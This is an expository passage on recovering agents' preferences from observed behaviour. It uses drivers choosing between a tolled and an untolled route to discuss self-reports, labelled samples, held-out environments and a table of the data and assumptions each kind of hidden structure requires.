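The observer could ask her whether she owns a tag and whether she thinks A is open. These are factual questions, and her answers could eliminate two rows of the table without any roadworks. Asking why she takes B is less reliable. A driver who has used the same road for years may give a sensible reason that she never considered at the time, and a smoker in denial may misreport what he wants. Her answer is still useful as a hypothesis, because it can suggest a feature the observer hadn't measured, such as the nursery, and a way to test it.

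A few labelled trajectories can show which motive a group represents. If three drivers in one group say they are avoiding the toll and the tag test agrees, the observer has some reason to interpret the rest of the group the same way. Labels can also help match types across states when the behaviour doesn't. But a small sample can easily miss a rare motive. To have a 95% chance of including at least one driver from a group that makes up 10% of the population, the observer needs to question 29 drivers chosen at random. Labels also can't sort the remaining drivers if two motives produce identical trips, so knowing that one driver on A likes quiet doesn't reveal which others do.

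When an experiment isn't possible, researchers can test a model in held-out environments. Tran and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence. Predicting held-out trips shows how well a model works for the same population and network. Predicting behaviour in a new place or period tests whether the model transfers. To check whether the model has recovered people's preferences, researchers need an intervention or data whose true parameters they know.

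Data from a held-out environment can separate models that ordinary trips cannot. The log-share scores and the reward for minutes and toll fit ordinary trips equally well, however many are observed, but for a day without the toll the scores predict that 60% of trips will take route A and the reward predicts 87%. If the reward is right, about 17 trips by different drivers on such a day should be enough on average to favour it by 20 to 1.

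A model may correctly forecast behavior in a new environment without having found the agent's preferences. Rawat and Rust point out that models without preferences can predict the effects of some policy changes if past policies varied enough. For example, a council that had changed the toll many times could use the effects of those changes to forecast the effect of the next one. The most demanding test therefore holds out a kind of change that does not appear in the model's data, so a model without preferences would have no precedent for it. Even a model that is right about what drivers want can fail that test if the change also alters what they believe, or if the model is wrong about how they plan.

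### Requirements for each kind of hidden structure

The table lists what an observer needs for each kind of model. The numbers of observations are for the simplest cases, and real data usually require more.

| Hidden structure | Data needed | Assumption needed | Ambiguity that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward shared by everyone | Behaviour in at least two sufficiently different environments | The reward stays the same, and the observer knows the agents' beliefs and planner | An added constant, and whether people want the same things for the same reasons |
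| Fixed types with different rewards | Panel data: three observations each for two types with independent choices, four if each choice depends on the last | There are a few distinct types, and they behave differently in situations they all meet | Motives that lead to the same behaviour, and the true number of types |
| Intentions that change | Long sequences from identified agents, with records of events that might cause a switch | Intentions persist, and agents share a small set of rewards | A new motive, a new strategy or the next step in a plan |
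| False or uncertain beliefs | Behaviour before and after the agent receives information, or cases where the observer knows what she believes | The observer can list the possible beliefs, and information doesn't change what the agent wants | A weak wish held with confidence, or a strong wish with little hope |
| Constraints | Cases where avoiding an option is very costly, or where someone lifts the constraint | The observer knows which agents face the same constraint | A prohibition or a very strong dislike |
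| Information missing from the record | Fuller records of what the agent knew | Agents choose nearly optimally and share a reward | Different information or different aims |
| Habit | Trips in order from identified agents, and a disruption to their routine | The model includes enough of the agent's past | Failure to reconsider, or a real liking for the familiar |
| Biased planning | Several tasks, some with known rewards | The agent plans in the same way in all of them | Whether the labels used as known rewards describe what the agent really wants |
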